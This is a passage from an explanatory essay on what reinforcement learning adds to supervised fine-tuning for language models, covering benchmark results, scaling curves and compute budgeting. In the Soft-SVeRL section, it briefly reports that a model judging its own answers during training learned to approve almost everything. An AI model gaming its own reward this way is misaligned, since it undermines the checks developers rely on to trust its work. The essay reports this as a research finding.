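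That experiment would test for new combinations of familiar steps. To look for a new step, researchers could take a correct answer from the trained model, find the step on which its success depends, and have the starting model continue from the text just before that step. Sampling only the next step takes much less compute than sampling whole answers. If the starting model never took that step or an equivalent one in 100,000 attempts, the probability of it doing so would be below about 0.003%. If it took the step 5% of the time, RL would only have made a familiar step more common. The problems should be newer than the pretraining data, and the checks on answers should be hard to pass by luck.

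A further comparison would separate the effect of RL from that of simple selection. Researchers could sample as many attempts from the starting model as the RL run used, then fine-tune a copy of the model on the correct ones. If the copy solved the same new problems as the RL-trained model, selecting good answers from the starting model would be enough. If only the RL-trained model solved them, its advantage would have to come from repeated sampling and updating, where each improvement makes further solutions easier to find.

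## What does RL add to demonstrations, and at what cost?

Developers usually run SFT first and RL second, then report the combined improvement. To find out what RL contributed, they also need the model's score after SFT alone. Testing a model trained with RL alone shows whether the demonstrations were necessary.

### When demonstrations do nearly all the work

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured all of these. They wrote a program that generates faulty set-ups for training AI models, each with a configuration file, performance summaries and log extracts. The model being studied has to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size and correct the settings. A second program checks each part of the answer exactly and gives partial credit. The 1,200 training tasks came with perfect answers to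 imitate.

Sagtani and Garg trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. Their RL runs used 60 updates of GRPO, each with eight answers to each of 16 tasks. They tested the model on 200 hard tasks and on 241 others with unfamiliar wording and new variants of the faults:

| Training | Hard tasks | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| RL only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
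| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The highest possible score is 1, so there was room to improve on SFT by at most 17.2 points on the hard tasks. RL alone had a shortfall of up to 67.5 points, which puts it about 50 points below SFT.

Before the main run, Sagtani and Garg chose to judge RL's contribution on tasks involving calculations or interacting faults. After SFT, RL added 0.22 points on the hard tasks of these kinds (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51). On the unfamiliar variants it added 0.33 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.68), which only just excludes zero. Both intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not the randomness of training, because each kind of training used a single seed.

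Sagtani and Garg suggest that RL added so little because the remaining errors were mostly systematic. The SFT model still made mistakes on 160 of the hard tasks, and on 95 of these its three attempts all got the same score. If the model misses the same part of a task every time, all the answers in a group get equal rewards, which gives GRPO no signal to learn from.

Three attempts are too few to establish this. Suppose each task had one remaining mistake, which the model avoided in 15% of its attempts. All three attempts at a task would then get the same score about 62% of the time, close to the 59% that Sagtani and Garg observed. Yet 73% of groups of eight attempts would contain different scores, which would give GRPO plenty to learn from. Sagtani and Garg present the explanation as a hypothesis, and measuring the spread of rewards within the training groups would test it better.

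RL may also have had too little training. Its 60 updates used 7,680 answers to at most 960 of the 1,200 training tasks, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on millions. Sagtani and Garg limit their conclusion to this amount of training. They tested only one small model and one RL algorithm, and the whole study cost $8.69 in computing.

The demonstrations were perfect, so a model that imitated them exactly would score 1, and RL could not surpass them. The experiment therefore compares only how well the two methods optimise, and SFT did far better.

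### When RL does better

Marsili and Gkioxari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, had no such demonstrations. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about the sizes and positions of objects in photographs. Without access to the photograph, the model writes a plan and a short program that calls other models to detect objects, estimate distances and describe what is in the picture. The reward has six parts. A Python interpreter checks the format and whether the program runs, while Gemini-2.5-Flash judges the plan's logic, its treatment of objects and spatial relationships, and whether the program follows the plan. Training used 800 questions without reference answers.

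Marsili and Gkioxari also used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the same starting model on outputs from the RL run that had earned a reward of at least 0.7. On Omni3D-Bench, a test of three-dimensional reasoning, SFT scored 38.3 and RL scored 44.0. The starting model had scored 37.5 with an older object detector, but the choice of detector made almost no difference on this test. RL also led by 69.5 to 64.5 on spatial reasoning questions for robots, but by only 75.9 to 74.5 on a counting test. The Omni3D-Bench scores come from 100 questions, so chance could account for part of the difference.

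The demonstrations for this version of SFT came from a weak teacher, because the model produced them itself during training. SFT also gave an answer with a reward of 0.7 as much weight as a perfect one and learned nothing from the failures. RL used both the differences in reward and the failures.

Gemini's answers would not necessarily have been better demonstrations. When Gemini wrote programs for Omni3D-Bench with the same tools, it scored 37.1, slightly below the untrained Qwen model. But its judgements helped raise Qwen's score to 43.9, which suggests Gemini was better at judging such programs than at writing them. On the robot questions, however, Gemini scored 68.7 and the RL-trained model 61.8 with the same detector, so imitating Gemini might have worked better there.

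Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, gave SFT a stronger teacher. They trained Command R7B, which had already learned from mathematics and programming demonstrations, to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". For RL, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, marked as satisfied. For SFT, the model imitated answers by GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times as large as the judge.

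On IFEval, an instruction-following test with exact checks, RL raised the score from 73.9% to 84.2%. SFT raised it to 81.9%, achieving nearly four-fifths of RL's gain. The two methods differed more on mathematics, which this training did not include. On MATH500, RL raised the score from 87.6% to 89.6%, while SFT lowered it to 83.6%.

How much RL helped depended on which model judged the answers. In shorter runs, the model gained 8.5 points with GPT-OSS-20B as judge and nothing with its own starting version as judge. Dash and colleagues also let the model judge its own answers during training. Without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1%.

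The three studies used different sources of demonstrations:

| Study | Source of demonstrations | Start | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagtani and Garg, hard tasks | Exact answers from a program | 30.9 | 82.8 | 32.5 |
| Dash and colleagues, IFEval | A much larger model | 73.9 | 81.9 | 84.2 |
| Marsili and Gkixoari, Omni3D-Bench | The model's own better attempts | 37.5 | 38.3 | 44.0 |

SFT did best where the demonstrations were perfect and worst where they came from the model itself, as the headroom identity would predict. But the studies also differ in other ways. Dash and colleagues ran RL for 500 updates, starting from a model that already did most of the task. Training length cannot explain all the differences in results, since Marsili and Gkixoari's run used only about 16,000 attempts, roughly twice as many as Sagtani and Garg's.

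RL can also add much more after SFT than Sagtani and Garg found. The first RL stage in DeepSeek-R1's training added 15 points on AIME 2024, because the small set of demonstrations before it had left far more room for improvement.

### Whether RL generalises better

RL could be worth using even when it adds little on the training task, if what the model learns transfers better to new tasks. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) supports this with experiments on arithmetic and navigation tasks, where models trained by RL on outcomes coped better than SFT models with written rules and visual variations they had not seen in training.

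Later results show a weaker contrast than the title suggests. Sagtani and Garg's SFT model improved by 51.5 points on unfamiliar variants and 51.9 on the hard tasks, so it had learned more than the training answers. However, their variants were mild and did not include a new subject. Cheng and colleagues tested larger changes. The Qwen model they trained on mathematics with SFT beat both RL-trained versions on graduate-level science questions, although SFT caused more forgetting overall.

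Part of RL's advantage may come from training on the model's own answers, which *Retaining by Doing* (2026) identifies as a major reason why RL causes less forgetting. These answers resemble what the model already does, so learning from them requires less change than copying a different style. Cheng and colleagues similarly attribute the heavier forgetting in their Gemma model to its demonstrations, which came from a larger Qwen model and suited the smaller Qwen model better.

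### The price of further progress

RL runs can continue to improve a model long after 60 updates, but each further gain costs more. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how the pass rate R rises with the amount of computing C. They fitted this curve to RL runs on mathematics problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

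$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. With B = 2, a run has made 1% of its eventual gain at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$. With B = 1, reaching 99% would take 99 times $C_{\text{mid}}$. A slow start is therefore weak evidence about where a run will end, although Khatri and colleagues leave the earliest part of training out of their fits because it is less regular.

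The ceiling, A, depends on the training method as well as on the model and the problems. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, and raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Three runs with identical settings suggest a margin of error of about 0.02, so the improvement is much larger than chance would explain. In the headroom identity, the gap between A and the best achievable reward is the part of the optimisation shortfall that more computing will not remove.

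Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into the ScaleRL recipe. Undoing these choices one at a time mostly changed how fast the model learned and had little effect on its performance ceiling. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short trial can favour the wrong method. A larger starting model also helped, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computing.

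Finding this out took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). The longest run used 100,000, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero also used 100,000 GPU-hours, on a slower type of processor, and this was 3.75% of the computing used to pretrain it.

### RL compared with longer thinking

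A developer can also improve results by letting a finished model reason at greater length, which uses more computing per question. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares this with RL training, using charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME problems, 100 times as much computing per question raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is roughly half as steep, so Ord estimates that RL would need 10,000 times as much computing to match the rise from 20% to 80%. The chart for o3 shows a similar slope.

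The factor of 10,000 is a round number. Ord's readings imply about 4,300 from the o1 chart and 7,400 from the o3 chart. Small errors in reading a chart change the result by thousands, because the factor grows exponentially with the number of percentage points.

Early increases in RL added little to the total computing used for training because RL began as a tiny share of it. If RL uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total. If the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this equal split in July 2025. In November that year, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before RL required too much computing to expand much further.

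Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the estimate because it rests on a few points from one company's charts. It also questions the forecast, because OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the cost. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at much smaller scales than OpenAI's runs. If OpenAI's curve became twice as steep, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100.

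A reader of the version of the essay that Ord posted in October 2025, *How well does RL scale*, also objected that RL raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping, so the model can do some tasks that it previously could not do however long it thought. Ord replied that most of RL's benefit still comes from making longer reasoning productive, so users have to pay for the extra computing every time they use the model. Epoch AI largely agrees, but estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

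The other objection is to Ord's suggestion that RL's shortage of information explains its poor returns. If RL needed 10,000 times as much computing as pretraining at every level of performance, its curve would lie further to the right on a logarithmic chart but rise just as steeply. For the curve to be flatter, something has to get worse during training, and one candidate is that answers get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, as it roughly did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, total computing grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in computing then allows only ten times as many updates, which would halve the slope. Ord accepted that a shortage of information could not explain the whole effect.

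### How far to trust the curves

In Ord's estimate, each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of percentage points, whereas Khatri and colleagues' curve levels off. Cheng and colleagues tested both assumptions by fitting a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) and the levelling curve to the first 200 updates of two RL runs on Qwen3-14B-Base. They then continued training to 350 updates, nearly twice the computing.

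Both formulas fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly and diverged only afterwards, so a good fit to early training doesn't show whether a ceiling is near. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming began to level off. Predictions were good for mathematics and less reliable for programming and planning.

Khatri and colleagues tested a little further, to almost three times the computing used for the fit for their larger model, but on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. Neither study supports forecasts over several factors of ten. Ord also estimates that RL would need a millionfold increase in computing to match the gain between successive early GPT models. That estimate relies on both his reading of the charts and a second uncertain conversion between kinds of computing.

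### Which to buy first, and when to stop

For a task with good demonstrations, the evidence favours starting with SFT, which takes little compute and can make the model succeed often enough for RL to work. Sagtani and Garg recommend that developers then compare the RL model with the SFT model on untouched test data before starting a longer RL run. Comparing the final model with the model from before SFT would credit RL with the whole gain. In their experiment, the whole gain was 51.8 points on the unfamiliar variants, and 51.5 of those came from SFT.

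SFT does not have to get as close to perfect as it did there. A small set of demonstrations was enough to prepare Razin and colleagues' model for RL, and with a larger set the model may make fewer of the varied errors that RL learns from. Demonstrations in an unfamiliar style can also damage the model's other skills. If the starting model already succeeds fairly often, as Command R7B did, a developer can go straight to RL.

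RL can also come first when the aim is to train several models, because one RL-trained model's answers can serve as demonstrations for smaller, cheaper ones.

Having a model attempt each problem several times can help a developer decide when to stop buying demonstrations. Suppose that after SFT a model solves 60% of new problems on its first attempt and 85% at least once in 16 attempts. If the successes are not lucky guesses, making them all reliable would raise first-attempt accuracy by 25 points, and RL can start working towards that without further demonstrations. On the other 15% of problems, most groups of attempts would contain only failures. Demonstrations are worth buying for those that an expert can solve. For the rest, the developer needs easier versions of the problems or rewards for partial progress.

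For problems the model sometimes solves, more demonstrations are worth buying only while they raise the score on new problems by more per dollar than RL does. A short RL run gives a first estimate of RL's gain per dollar. The fitted curves have proved reliable only up to two or three times the computing already spent, so it is safer to double the RL budget in stages and compare RL with demonstrations again after each doubling.
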